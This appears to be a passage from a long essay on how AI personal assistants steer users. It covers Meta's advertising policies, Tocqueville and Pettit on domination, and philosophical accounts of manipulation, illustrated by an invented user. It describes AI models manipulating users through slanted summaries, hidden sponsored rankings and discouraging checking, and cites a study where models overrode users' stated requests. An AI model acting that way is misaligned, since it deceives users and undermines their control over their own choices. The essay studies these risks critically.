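Privacy law can still limit some steering. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help decide which ads and posts they see. The change excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea because of their privacy laws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta will start mining AI chatbot conversations to target users with ads* (2025). The laws blocked this form of steering in those places by preventing Meta from using the data it required, but they would not have blocked steering that needs no data.

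Lyon calls appeals to privacy only "a partial response" to surveillance, and they are an even smaller part of any response to soft control. Remedies for steering have to address what the assistant produces. The assistant could list the emails it left out of the briefing, or let Denise require it to ask before dropping a regular evening from her plan. Competition alone is unlikely to bring about such remedies. As Yeung points out about search engines, users can hardly ever detect that something relevant is missing, so they have little reason to switch.

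### Muse, advertising and the intention economy

Meta applies different advertising policies to its two assistants. Since December 2025 it has used conversations with Meta AI to personalise ads in most of the world. In an example from Fortune (2025), someone who asks for help with a family holiday might then see videos about family travel and ads for hotels. Meta said it would not put ads in the conversation itself, or use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics, to choose ads. 9to5Mac reported that, at the time of the announcement, the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta's AI products.

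Muse has stricter terms. Users can stop Meta from training its models on their interactions, and Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems, which is a worthwhile limit on surveillance. If Meta keeps that promise, Denise can ask Muse about a lump in her breast without the conversation itself causing her to see ads for health insurance.

Meta concedes that shopping can still influence ads indirectly, and one plausible route is through the shop's own reporting. If Muse buys Denise a pair of walking boots, the shop may report the sale to Meta, as many businesses already report what their customers do, and Meta may then show her ads for rucksacks. In that case Meta learns about the purchase even though her conversation stays private. Watching and steering then form a loop, because Muse influences what she buys and the purchase influences what Meta shows her.

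The promise about conversations also doesn't cover which boots Muse recommends. Muse could favour one brand within the conversation without sending any of that conversation to the advertising systems. There is no evidence that it does this, but a rule about where information may go can't by itself prevent it.

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at Cambridge, anticipated a market built around such moments. *Beware the Intention Economy*, which they published in December 2024, describes "a digital marketplace for commodified signals of 'intent'", as quoted by Fast Company Middle East. Social networks have long sold attention, with advertisers paying to appear where people are looking. In an intention economy, companies would trade in what people plan to do. An ordinary advertiser has to guess from Denise's browsing that she may want a holiday, but her assistant knows because she has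 asked it for a week by the sea in May with her sister for under $1,500. That request is worth more to a hotel than the guess, particularly if the hotel can respond before she looks at others.

The researchers expect companies to go further than recording such requests. In a University of Cambridge statement, they say developers are already building AI tools to elicit, infer and collect people's plans, and to manipulate and commodify them. Eliciting plans can be both surveillance and soft control. If the assistant asks Denise whether she would like a break in the spring, her answer gives the provider information, and the question itself may have made her want to go. This is why Chaudhary and Penn worry that such systems could affect even what people "want to want".

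Their paper is a warning based on a close reading of technical and critical literature, including unpublished work, so it shows what researchers and companies were exploring but not that anyone has built the market. Meta's stated policy on Muse would block the most direct version of that market, in which the company uses people's conversations for its advertisers' campaigns.

A seller can buy influence over Denise without buying information about her. A hotel chain could pay an assistant's provider to suggest its hotels first to anyone who mentions the sea. The chain would learn nothing about these people unless they booked, and the provider could truthfully promise that it never sells or shares a conversation. A rule requiring assistants to disclose paid recommendations would cover this deal, but a privacy rule might not.

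## Political theory: benevolent rule and unaccountable power

A provider that takes a hotel chain's money to steer Denise has an obvious conflict of interest. Political theorists have also asked what could be wrong with a power that has no such conflict and treats people well. The French politician and writer Alexis de Tocqueville gave the best-known answer in "What Sort of Despotism Democratic Nations Have to Fear", a chapter in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840).

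### A guardian instead of a tyrant

Tocqueville expected despotism in a democracy to reach everyone without tormenting them. A Roman emperor could take a subject's property or life but couldn't run people's daily affairs, so his tyranny ruined a few people and left most others alone. In a democracy, Tocqueville imagined an "immense and tutelary power", a guardian that would see to people's security, foresee their needs and manage their main concerns. A parent does much the same, but to prepare the child to manage without help. This power would prefer to keep its subjects in childhood, and would end by sparing them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

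Tocqueville thought equality and isolation invited such a power. In older societies, nobles and self-governing towns stood between the ruler and ordinary people. Equality removes these and leaves nobody rich or strong enough to resist the state alone. People also withdraw into a small circle of family and friends, so they get little practice at acting with strangers. They don't feel humiliated by a central power, because it stands above everyone alike. The Cosmos Institute's lecture on Tocqueville and AI, *Greatness and the Machine*, says that a person who submits loses freedom but not equality.

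Tocqueville worried most about government control of small matters. Major orders are rare and people notice them, but he thought minor ones come every day, never seem worth resisting, and gradually wear away the habit of deciding. He even suspected that freedom matters less in great affairs than in small ones, because people who no longer run their own lives will also choose bad rulers. Companies that sell AI assistants have instead protected users' control over larger actions. Their assistants need approval to send, pay or delete, but decide for themselves what to schedule on a Thursday evening.

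He had seen institutions in America that resisted this decline. In townships and on juries, people learned to govern by handling small public matters together, and in voluntary associations they got things done without waiting for the state. In his next chapter he added a free press, which lets an isolated person who has been wronged appeal to everyone else. Two of these remedies appear in Denise's week. The choir is an association and the vote on the swimming pool is local self-government, but her assistant dropped the choir and reduced the vote to a four-sentence summary.

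Tocqueville based the chapter's forecast on history and observation, not measurements. Elected governments have since taken over much of the work he listed, including pensions and health care. Friedrich Hayek and others have used his argument against the welfare state, but people in countries with generous benefits still vote, strike and start clubs, so being looked after doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from acting for themselves.

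### Where the comparison with an assistant fails

Tocqueville was writing about a state, which can tax and imprison people, whereas a private company can do little worse to Denise than close her account. The guardian he described also sought to be the only source of its subjects' happiness, but Denise has a doctor, a bank and a sister, and she can choose among several competing providers.

Tocqueville's guardian also worked through uniform rules, which constrained even the most original people. An assistant plans a different week for each user, and it could help an eccentric person stay eccentric. But personal plans can also hide shared problems, a disadvantage Tocqueville didn't have to consider. People who live under the same silly rule can complain about it together. Denise and her neighbour never see each other's plans, so they may not find out that both have lost their Thursdays.

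The most important difference seems to be that Denise chose her assistant and can cancel it. Tocqueville did not think choice removed the problem. He expected people to elect their guardians and console themselves for being supervised by thinking that they had chosen their supervisors. He still much preferred this to giving the same powers to people who answered to nobody, which he called the worst form democratic despotism could take. Unlike his voters, Denise can leave without persuading a majority to join her, but she has no vote on how the provider runs the assistant.

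One could also object that every good teacher guides people before they can judge for themselves. The Cosmos Institute lecture answers that a teacher sets questions so that the pupil can one day set her own, while a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. A subscription business has a reason to be content with that too. But plumbers also benefit from repeat customers, and nobody thinks they keep those customers in childhood. The lecture's answer is more convincing when an assistant helps someone plan a life or judge a public question than when it orders groceries.

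### Equal on paper

Denise and the provider have a contract that either can end. Dimitrios Halikias (2025), in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, explains why Tocqueville distrusted such arrangements. An aristocrat's servant had a particular master, and custom gave both of them duties. A servant in a democracy agreed by contract to obey his master while he worked, and otherwise the two were equal citizens. Tocqueville called this an "imaginary equality", because the servant still depended on the master for a living. The contract also released the master from the old duty to protect his servants, since he now owed them only what it stated.

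Halikias draws from this an account of impersonal domination, in which people reject any personal master but submit to the market, the bureaucracy and public opinion, which no particular person directs. Tocqueville's economic example was the factory worker, who could leave any one employer but had to work for some employer. Similarly, in matters of opinion, people who refused to defer to any individual's judgement deferred to the majority's without being forced, because it convinced them.

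Some of what assistants do would fit this description. If every assistant on the market came to favor short, cheerful replies, families might start to write to each other that way without anyone deciding it. Halikias contrasts Tocqueville's view with that of present-day "republican" philosophers (named for the Roman republic, not the American party), who look for a person or group with the power to impose its will. For an assistant there usually is such a group, because the provider's employees can change it at short notice.

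### Pettit's three conditions

The philosopher Philip Pettit, the leading republican of this kind, thinks a person can be unfree even if nobody ever interferes with her. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics, but kindly lets her say what she likes at election time. She can speak freely only because he permits it. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and he says this employer dominates the worker.

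*Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) says that one person dominates another to the extent that they meet three conditions: they have the capacity to interfere, they can do so at will and with impunity, and they can do so in certain choices that the other person is in a position to make. Suppose Denise's provider installs an update on Wednesday night that makes assistants leave out any regular activity the user has missed twice.

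In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. He also includes agenda-setting and manipulation, though philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The update hides the rehearsal from Denise, who relies on her plan. Pettit has written elsewhere, comparing options to doors, that nobody should be able to close, jam or conceal one with impunity. He originally required a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse, so a pattern in the model that nobody at the company noticed wouldn't be interference. But the condition concerns the capacity to interfere, which a provider has as long as it can send out updates. Pettit adds that a dominator has to know about its power, as a software company does, though Denise doesn't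 have to know about it.

The provider can make such changes at will, as OpenAI did with the dots' requests for permission. It is less clear whether it can do so with impunity. Courts and regulators can punish some changes, and Pettit accepts that social norms and the fear of disgrace can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without the law. For example, Anthropic has publicly promised not to put paid placements in Claude, and would look very bad if somebody found one. But all of these checks depend on somebody noticing the change. A secret deal with an advertiser leaves contracts and payments that a journalist might find, whereas a slight change in which emails count as urgent leaves users with almost no evidence. The provider therefore has the most impunity when the assistant is organising and explaining, which it also does without needing approval.

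Pettit's last condition limits the complaint to the basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs, communicating and associating with others. He doesn't think people need protection from every trivial interference, so the two unwanted ready meals probably don't count, but the choir, the reply to her sister and the vote do. An assistant that manages everything affects most of these liberties, far more than one that only booked flights would.

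On Pettit's account, the provider dominates Denise to some degree even if every change it makes is for her good. Delegation can still be acceptable. Pettit points out that an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drinks cupboard. If Denise had told her assistant to leave out evening events in any week with a deadline, and could withdraw the instruction, the missing rehearsal would be her own doing. The provider's Wednesday update has the same effect on her calendar, but she didn't ask for it and may have no way to reverse it.

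Some people who object to unequal power would disagree. Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit's 2026 paper replies, thinks the real evil is ranking below another person in a relationship that both are aware of. He holds that an individual can't be inferior to a company in this sense, so he would need some other objection to the provider, especially if Denise never thinks about it.

### Do algorithms dominate people or protect them?

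In *Digital Domination*, Matthew Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms already meet Pettit's conditions. He imagines a man who shops online for an engagement ring in a private browsing window so that ring advertisements don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he changes his behaviour to suit the system, as a servant might to suit a master's temper. The example isn't very strong, because the private window solves his problem without inconveniencing him.

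Hamilton gives a better example, the ranking of posts on social media. He cites Wall Street Journal reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected proposals to limit inflammatory material on Facebook because he feared they would hurt the business. The people who then saw the material had no say in the decision. Hamilton admits that recent research has eased some fears about how feeds affect people's opinions. He thinks his argument still holds, because power can dominate people even when it isn't used. Experiments could therefore hardly refute his claim, which will bother anyone who doesn't already share Pettit's view of freedom.

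Hamilton also describes domination of whole political communities. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI cut off his access. The decision may well have been sensible, but the town's voters had no way to hold the company to account for it. Hamilton thinks national governments are too slow and too small to control multinational companies by themselves.

He concedes that television and newspapers have a similar power to shape opinion. If so, domination is very common, and it matters how much of it there is and what limits it. Rival papers and thousands of readers can see a newspaper's slant, but only Denise saw her summary of the swimming pool question, and she had no other version to compare it with.

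*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from the same theory and defends automation, mainly in government. A police officer who may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion" has a lot of discretion, and the people he stops depend on how he uses it. A camera that issues tickets for running red lights has no will of its own, so on Pettit's definition it can't dominate anyone. It applies the same rule to every driver, and drivers gain nothing by flattering it. Sparks and Jayaram think that even a rule that serves the people who wrote it is better than a fresh decision each time, because people can learn the rule and plan around it.

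Some of this applies to Denise. A human secretary might dislike her sister and lose the letters, or expect gratitude for arranging a free Thursday. Grudges are less likely with software, and it can do the work without anyone at the provider seeing her messages.

But Sparks and Jayaram attach conditions. The people's representatives should introduce the system, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should weigh only factors that everyone could accept. In their example, a bank's lending algorithm just carries out the bankers' will if customers neither choose the bankers nor have any way to challenge a refusal. A commercial assistant looks much more like the bank than like the traffic camera. It also has no rule that people can learn, since no provider publishes one for picking six emails out of forty, and a language model probably doesn't follow one that anybody could write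 down. Hamilton reads the two arguments as compatible, which seems correct because today's assistants don't meet most of the conditions under which automation reduces domination.

Sparks and Jayaram also suggest why people might feel uneasy about an automated decision even when it is fair. A person can blame a judge or an official, who may feel the blame and respond to it, but it makes no sense to resent a traffic camera. The designers can plead that they never foresaw the particular case. Denise could complain to the provider about the choir, and that might fix the problem, but she would struggle to find anyone who had decided that she shouldn't sing.

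### A provider that never misuses its power

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that unused power makes people unfree in the way Pettit claims. They think freedom is the absence of interference, but *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* explains that, for them, how free a person is now depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with her later. On this view, a slave with a kind master is unfree because masters usually interfere eventually. The philosopher Goldwater notes that this makes the slave's unfreedom a matter of likelihood, which Pettit rejects.

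Suppose two providers each have a 2 per cent chance of slanting Denise's summaries this year. The risk is low with the first because its chief executive is scrupulous, and with the second because outside auditors would catch it. If only the odds matter, Denise is equally free with both. A republican would say she is freer with the second, because with the first she depends on one person's character.

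Republicans often support this with cases of appeasement. Hamilton repeats Pettit's example of someone who lavishes praise on a bad-tempered partner to avoid an outburst. The praise makes an outburst less likely, but it would be odd to call the person freer for having to give it. Carter and Shnayderman offer a good reply for Carter and Kramer's side, which is that liberals also count interference as reducing freedom when it would happen if the person acted differently. The partner would have an outburst if the praise stopped, so the person isn't free to stop, and explaining this doesn't require a special theory of domination.

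The last case is the provider that would treat Denise well whatever she did. The odds of interference would have to include what happens when the scrupulous chief executive retires or the company runs short of money. Once those possibilities are included, the two theories may often agree. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers two explanations for such agreement. Domination might be nothing more than probable interference, or it might be a separate thing that usually accompanies probable interference.

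The two views require different evidence. To estimate the probability, Denise would need to know how often providers have used changes like the Wednesday update against their users, but personal agents haven't been on sale long enough for anyone to have a good record. The most useful changes to count are also the ones users can't detect. It is much easier to find out whether an outsider can inspect the assistant or a user can reverse an update, so even someone who agrees with Carter and Kramer has a practical reason to look at these checks first.

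### Is the right to leave enough?

The provider may still have power over Denise even though she can cancel whenever she likes. Hamilton rejects the argument that being free to leave removes a provider's power in the case of social media, for two reasons. Leaving can be extremely difficult when a service has become part of ordinary life, as email has. A person who leaves also still lives among people who stayed, and under the politicians those people elect.

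The right to cancel also protects Denise less as leaving gets more expensive. On the invented figures for her case, the provider's power over her grew about sixfold in two years, although the contract and the cancel button hadn't changed. A republican can say that the provider came to dominate her more. It is therefore a mistake to assess whether she is free to leave only when she signs up.

Denise may also have nowhere better to go. Like Tocqueville's factory worker, she could change providers but would still need one. Switching would be a useful way to punish a company that had treated her badly, but it wouldn't help with omissions she never notices or with practices all the companies share, such as deciding what counts as important without the user.

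The swimming pool vote illustrates Hamilton's second reason, which is the hardest to answer. In that invented example, the cost-first summary made the pool lose by 40 votes. If Denise had been one of the people it swayed and had cancelled in time, the pool would still have lost by 38.

So the right to leave is valuable, especially early on, but it isn't enough. Pettit's 1996 article lists three ways to reduce domination: protecting the weak, regulating what the strong do with their resources, and giving the weak resources of their own. A usable export of Denise's records would be such a resource, because it would make leaving easier. Hamilton adds that people should be able to see why an algorithm recommended something and overrule it. For Denise, the Sunday plan could include a note that choir was left out because she skipped it twice, with a button to put it back.

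Users could also bargain together, which was one of Emerson's remedies. But Thomas Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Similarly, a union of a million subscribers might get the provider to begin every summary the way most of them like, and Denise, who likes it another way, would then have to contend with the union as well as the provider. Simpson's argument is about states, though, and a user outvoted in such a union could still cancel their subscription.

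### Many users and a few providers

The swimming pool vote involves one town and one provider. If most people in a country let a handful of companies' assistants brief them, the same thing could happen to many decisions at once. The Cosmos Institute lecture describes a fictional journalist, Elena, whose assistant helps her work faster and pleases her editor. Her rivals use the same assistant, so they all start from the same view of the subject, and nobody writes the story that would have contradicted it. None of them has done anything foolish, but Tocqueville's free press loses some of its value because that value depends on reporters noticing different things.

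An anonymous prize essay published by the Cosmos Institute argues that the state Tocqueville feared would still need its subjects to work, vote, administer and fight, and so would have a reason to keep them fairly capable. If AI can do most of these jobs, the state may lose that reason.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the general argument that economies, cultures and governments have served human interests partly because they couldn't run without human workers, audiences and citizens. A government that relies on taxes from wages, for example, has to care somewhat about wage earners. As AI takes over the work, the pressure to serve human interests weakens. This can happen without any AI system seizing power or even misbehaving. Each replacement of people by AI can look sensible, and those who hold out are at a competitive disadvantage. Losing influence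 in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in others, since people with less economic weight will usually have less political influence.

An obvious objection to the argument about gradual disempowerment is that people would have capable assistants of their own. Denise has never had time to read the town's budget, but an assistant could read it every year, warn her when it affected her interests and help her find others who shared them. People could also still vote to tax the companies or limit what they automate. On this view, AI might make ordinary citizens harder to ignore. The argument is mainly about incentives, and it doesn't establish how quickly people would lose influence or that they would fail to react.

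The objection is serious, but it assumes that the assistant would warn Denise about a threat to her interests even if the threat came from its own provider, and that she would still be willing to act on the warning with other people. The prize essay is fairly hopeful about the second assumption. Its author argues that voluntary associations could grow more important as other institutions need people less, because a chess club can't manage without players, even if a state might one day manage without capable citizens. A choir needs singers in the same way, but they may stop coming if their assistants leave rehearsals out of their calendars.

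## When influence counts as manipulation

Many people would call it manipulation if Denise's assistant kept her away from choir by leaving rehearsals out of her weekly schedule. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, but philosophers disagree about the exact definition. The definition matters because calling something manipulation usually implies that it was wrong, even if it turned out well. Anyone who objects to an assistant's steering needs to know whether to call it manipulation or make a different objection.

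### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Suppose the provider wants Denise to switch to a more expensive plan. If it truthfully tells her that the plan would check her bills for mistakes, it is persuading her rationally, because she can weigh that reason. If it threatens to delete two years of her records unless she switches, it is coercing her by leaving her only one acceptable option. She pays because her judgement still works under the threat. If the provider falsely claims that her current plan is about to end, it is deceiving her.

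*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) both treat deception as one kind of manipulation. But people can also manipulate others by saying only true things. In an example from the second paper, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes.

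Many tactics are neither rational persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten, including charm, nagging and making someone feel guilty. Most definitions of manipulation try to cover only some of this influence. If all of it counted, so would dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit is poor evidence of how a person will work.

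### Five accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily find out. They cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which allegedly described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements. If it had, a girl who saw an advertisement for diet pills on a bad day would probably have thought the timing was a coincidence.

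But a teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, and people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that when guilt or temptation is used openly, the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. Once the target notices the strategy, she can take it into account like any other consideration. This reply doesn't work well for nagging, which depends on the parents noticing it.

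Another common view is that manipulation bypasses reason. The clearest example would be a subliminal message to drink Coke, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Read strictly, this definition covers almost nothing, because even the target of a guilt trip thinks about what to do, but a looser reading covers every appeal to feeling, including graphic warnings about smoking. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation subverts reason instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, and does so through that person's own reasoning. Nagging is again a difficult case, because parents who buy the phone to get a quiet house may be responding to a good reason.

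Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. On this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways, leaving him with false beliefs, groundless suspicions and a jealous rage. The account also explains how someone could manipulate a traveller by reminding her of real plane crashes, because her beliefs would be true but she would give the crashes too much attention.

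Emotional blackmail doesn't seem to require a trick. If Denise's sister threatened to stop speaking to her unless she came in March, and meant it, Denise would be right to believe the threat and to fear it. Noggle has since argued that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. But Denise might sensibly decide that keeping her relationship with her sister is worth a weekend of packing boxes.

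Pressure is central to Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's account of manipulation. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. She could have refused, so he hasn't coerced her, but he hasn't given her a medical reason either. This account can't explain how Iago manipulates Othello, because Iago mostly lets him feel that he is reaching his own conclusions. Most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation.

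Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* starts from the fact that manipulation is sometimes open, and defines it as careless influence. Manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what they want. His *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, and so have no particular interest in whether it is true. Klenk now calls this indifference, because "carelessness" made manipulators sound lazy when many of them plan meticulously. His definition may cover too much. A job applicant who wears a suit because suits get people hired is just as indifferent to whether the suit is evidence of anything, and it would be harsh to call her a manipulator.

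Shlomo Cohen doubts that any single definition of manipulation will work. He thinks cases of manipulation resemble one another in several ways, but that none of these similarities is common to all of them. More practically, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether that feature is a problem.

### Three things an assistant might do

Denise's assistant could influence her in three ways that people might plausibly call manipulative. Suppose first that someone at the provider chose each of them on purpose.

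When Denise asks for pasta sauce, the assistant lists four jars. The first is there because its maker paid for the position, which the screen doesn't mention. When she asks about the swimming pool vote, the assistant gives her four true sentences, all about the cost. When she asks whether to read her insurer's letter herself, it replies that she has had a long week and that it has already taken care of the letter, so she feels looked after and doesn't open it.

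| | Sponsored sauce first | True summary, costs only | Warm reply that discourages checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No |
| Subverting reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery | Yes, if she takes the order as advice | Yes | Yes, if she becomes too confident |
| Pressure | No | No | Perhaps mildly |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Depends on the motive | Yes |

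Listing the sponsored sauce first resembles the cafeteria's placing healthier food at eye level. Susser and colleagues call the cafeteria's arrangement "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and uses a bias in how they choose. They add that a manipulative nudge can still be justified if it does enough good. The cafeteria can cite its customers' health as a justification, but the provider can cite only the sauce maker's payment. If the sponsored sauce happened to be the best one for Denise, she would be wrong only about why it came first, so the trickery would have done her little harm. On Klenk's account, this makes no difference to whether she was manipulated, because the provider would have put a worse sauce first just as readily for the same payment.

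The summary works much like the plane crashes. Denise could find out what it leaves out by reading the three-page official text, so the influence isn't very well hidden, but she asked for a summary to avoid reading those pages. One-sided truth is normal in a campaign leaflet, and readers allow for it because they know who printed the leaflet, but Denise has no such warning about her assistant.

The provider's motive matters to Klenk's verdict on the summary. An employee who honestly believed that cost should decide the vote would be trying to show people a reason, even if he did it unfairly. If he had instead tested ten openings and kept the one that changed the most votes, he would be indifferent to reasons in Klenk's sense.

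Of these acts, only the warm reply involves anything like pressure. Like the doctor's patient, Denise might feel that checking would be a snub. But a good friend might tell her the same thing, and nobody would object. Denise would have good reason to be grateful for the friend's kindness, though it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had read the letter correctly. On most of these accounts, the reply becomes manipulative when the provider uses Denise's gratitude to give her unearned confidence that the letter was read correctly.

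### When nobody meant to manipulate

Somebody has to agree to a sponsorship deal, but training could produce both the summary and the warm reply without anyone at the provider wanting them. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A language model can imitate manipulative writing in the text it learns from. Developers also train models on people's approval or behaviour, and manipulating people may be one way for a model to score well. People might, for instance, rate an authoritative-sounding answer highly even when it is wrong.

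Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of AI manipulation using four elements. If the provider trained its assistant to keep people subscribed, these elements would apply to the warm reply as follows.

- **Incentives:** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. Here, discouraging Denise from looking elsewhere might help to keep her subscribed.
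- **Intent:** A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness.
- **Covertness:** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Denise notices the warmth but probably not its effect on her checking.
- **Harm:** One proposed test is whether the person would have been better off without the action. If the assistant has misread the letter and she misses a deadline, the answer is easy.

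A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never learn to act on it, so the incentive alone doesn't establish manipulation. Intent is meant to separate a reliable pattern from an accident. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. Suppose Denise starts to find the assistant's warmth cloying and reads more of her letters herself. If the assistant becomes brisk and expert-sounding, and she stops reading them again, the warmth begins to look like a means to an end. If it stays as warm as before, it may just have a friendly style. However, researchers haven't agreed on how to measure intent, and they can't look up a list of aims in a company's model.

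Harm is also difficult to measure because people change anyway. Researchers have to estimate what Denise would have believed or wanted without the assistant, then decide whether the difference was bad. Some researchers avoid that judgement by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn, even though it has to influence them to be useful.

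Even among people, manipulation may not require a conscious plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem designed to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about the means.

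Many of the definitions are stricter and require intention, including those of Susser and colleagues and Renzo. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle as defining manipulation by what someone intentionally does to another person's attitudes. On these accounts, the costs-only summary would not be manipulation if nobody intended it and the model had no intent even in Carroll's sense. Denise would still have read the same four sentences and might have voted the same way. On Klenk's account, the summary could still be manipulation, as long as the pattern wasn't an accident and didn't arise from any concern to show her reasons.

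*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows how hard it can be to classify influence as manipulation. Yang first found that six models held on to views of a user formed earlier in a conversation. When the user then asked for something that conflicted with those views, some models resisted and others changed what they wrote. In a later study with 360 participants, some received a letter suspending an arrangement instead of one cancelling it. Of these participants, 75 per cent sent the suspension letter, including 11 who said at the end that they wanted to cancel. The assistant had changed what those 11 people did without changing their minds. A model that does this may be acting on what looks like a sincere guess about what the user really wants, so it fits the usual picture of a manipulator poorly.

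The philosophers disagree about how to treat unintended influence. Some drop the requirement of intention, some say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, and some deny that software can manipulate at all. The most useful proposal for Denise is to hold designers responsible when they didn't take enough care to prevent such influence. She can't inspect the model's aims, but a court or journalist could ask whether the provider ever checked the model's summaries for slant. Carroll and colleagues also insist that talking about a system's intent doesn't excuse the people who built it.

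### Does disclosure cure it?

Labelling, the obvious remedy for hidden influence, can leave most of the effect in place. Take an invented example in which an assistant shows 100 shoppers four sauces, one of them sponsored. If the sauces appeared in random order, 25 people would choose the sponsored one. When it is always first and has no label, 50 do, so the provider has manipulated 25 extra people into buying it. When the assistant adds the word "sponsored", 46 do. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues, because the provider still gets 21 extra sales even though everyone can now easily see that the maker paid for the position.

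Susser and colleagues would do better to accept that a clear label ends the manipulation. They could instead say that the influence is still hidden, because shoppers don't notice how much the order affects them. But people rarely notice the exact effect of order, colour or tone, so this answer would make manipulation nearly universal. It also fits poorly with their claim that people escape manipulation when they can understand an influence and take it into account. If the label does end the manipulation, the remaining 21 sales may be harmless, since many people don't care which sauce they buy, or the objection to them may have to be something other than manipulation.

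*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. It accepts that covertness is generally a good indicator, but says that relying on it can backfire in some cases. Carroll and colleagues give covertness a larger role. They argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. A tired shopper who resents the sponsored jar but takes it anyway fits neither description. She hasn't agreed to the influence, but she hasn't been coerced either, because she could have taken one of the three other jars in front of her.

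On the other accounts a label changes less. It corrects the false belief that the assistant has put the best sauce first, but the top jar may still get more attention than it deserves, so some of the trickery remains. On Klenk's account the payment still determines the order, although the label gives Denise a reason to be sceptical. Pressure doesn't depend on secrecy, as the example of the doctor's patient shows.

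Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on what the provider discloses. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. It also presents an interface that reveals manipulative tactics, and uses changes in people's beliefs to test whether the interface protects them. Under this definition, telling Denise that the assistant is steering her to vote against the pool would end the manipulation. Telling her that it uses "selective emphasis" might not, because she still wouldn't know which way it was steering her.

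A notice is most useful when Denise can act on it. "This summary covers only the costs; the case for the pool is on page two" would take her a few seconds to read and largely correct the omission. A permanent warning that summaries may leave things out would protect the provider more than Denise. For the insurer's letter, a link to the paragraph about her deadline would probably help more than any statement about the assistant's tone.

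### Soft control without manipulation

Leaving choir out of the plan changes what Denise encounters, without necessarily giving her a false belief. Philosophers disagree about whether arranging someone's situation in this way is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer so that a psychiatric ward will take him in. The psychiatrist realizes he is faking, but hospital rules force her to admit him. He has tricked the officer, but he has left the psychiatrist no other option without deceiving her. Claudia Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for cases like the officer's, in which someone tampers with another person's mind.

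Carroll and colleagues suggest that some omissions could instead be an exercise of coercive power, as when a search engine that people rely on for their options hides results to serve its own objective. That term seems too strong for the choir example, because Denise knows where the rehearsals are and nobody would stop her from attending. It would fit better if the assistant hid every competing provider from someone who no longer knew how to look for one.

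Some soft control isn't manipulation on any of the five accounts. Suppose the assistant tells Denise every Sunday that it has left choir out of her schedule because she has a report due, and offers to put it back. The reason is true and relevant to her decision, the assistant gives it because it is relevant, and she doesn't feel pressured. Each week she agrees. After two years she has stopped singing, and one company's product has proposed about a hundred of her weekly schedules. She can't say that anyone manipulated her, but she has good reason to wonder whether she still runs her own life.

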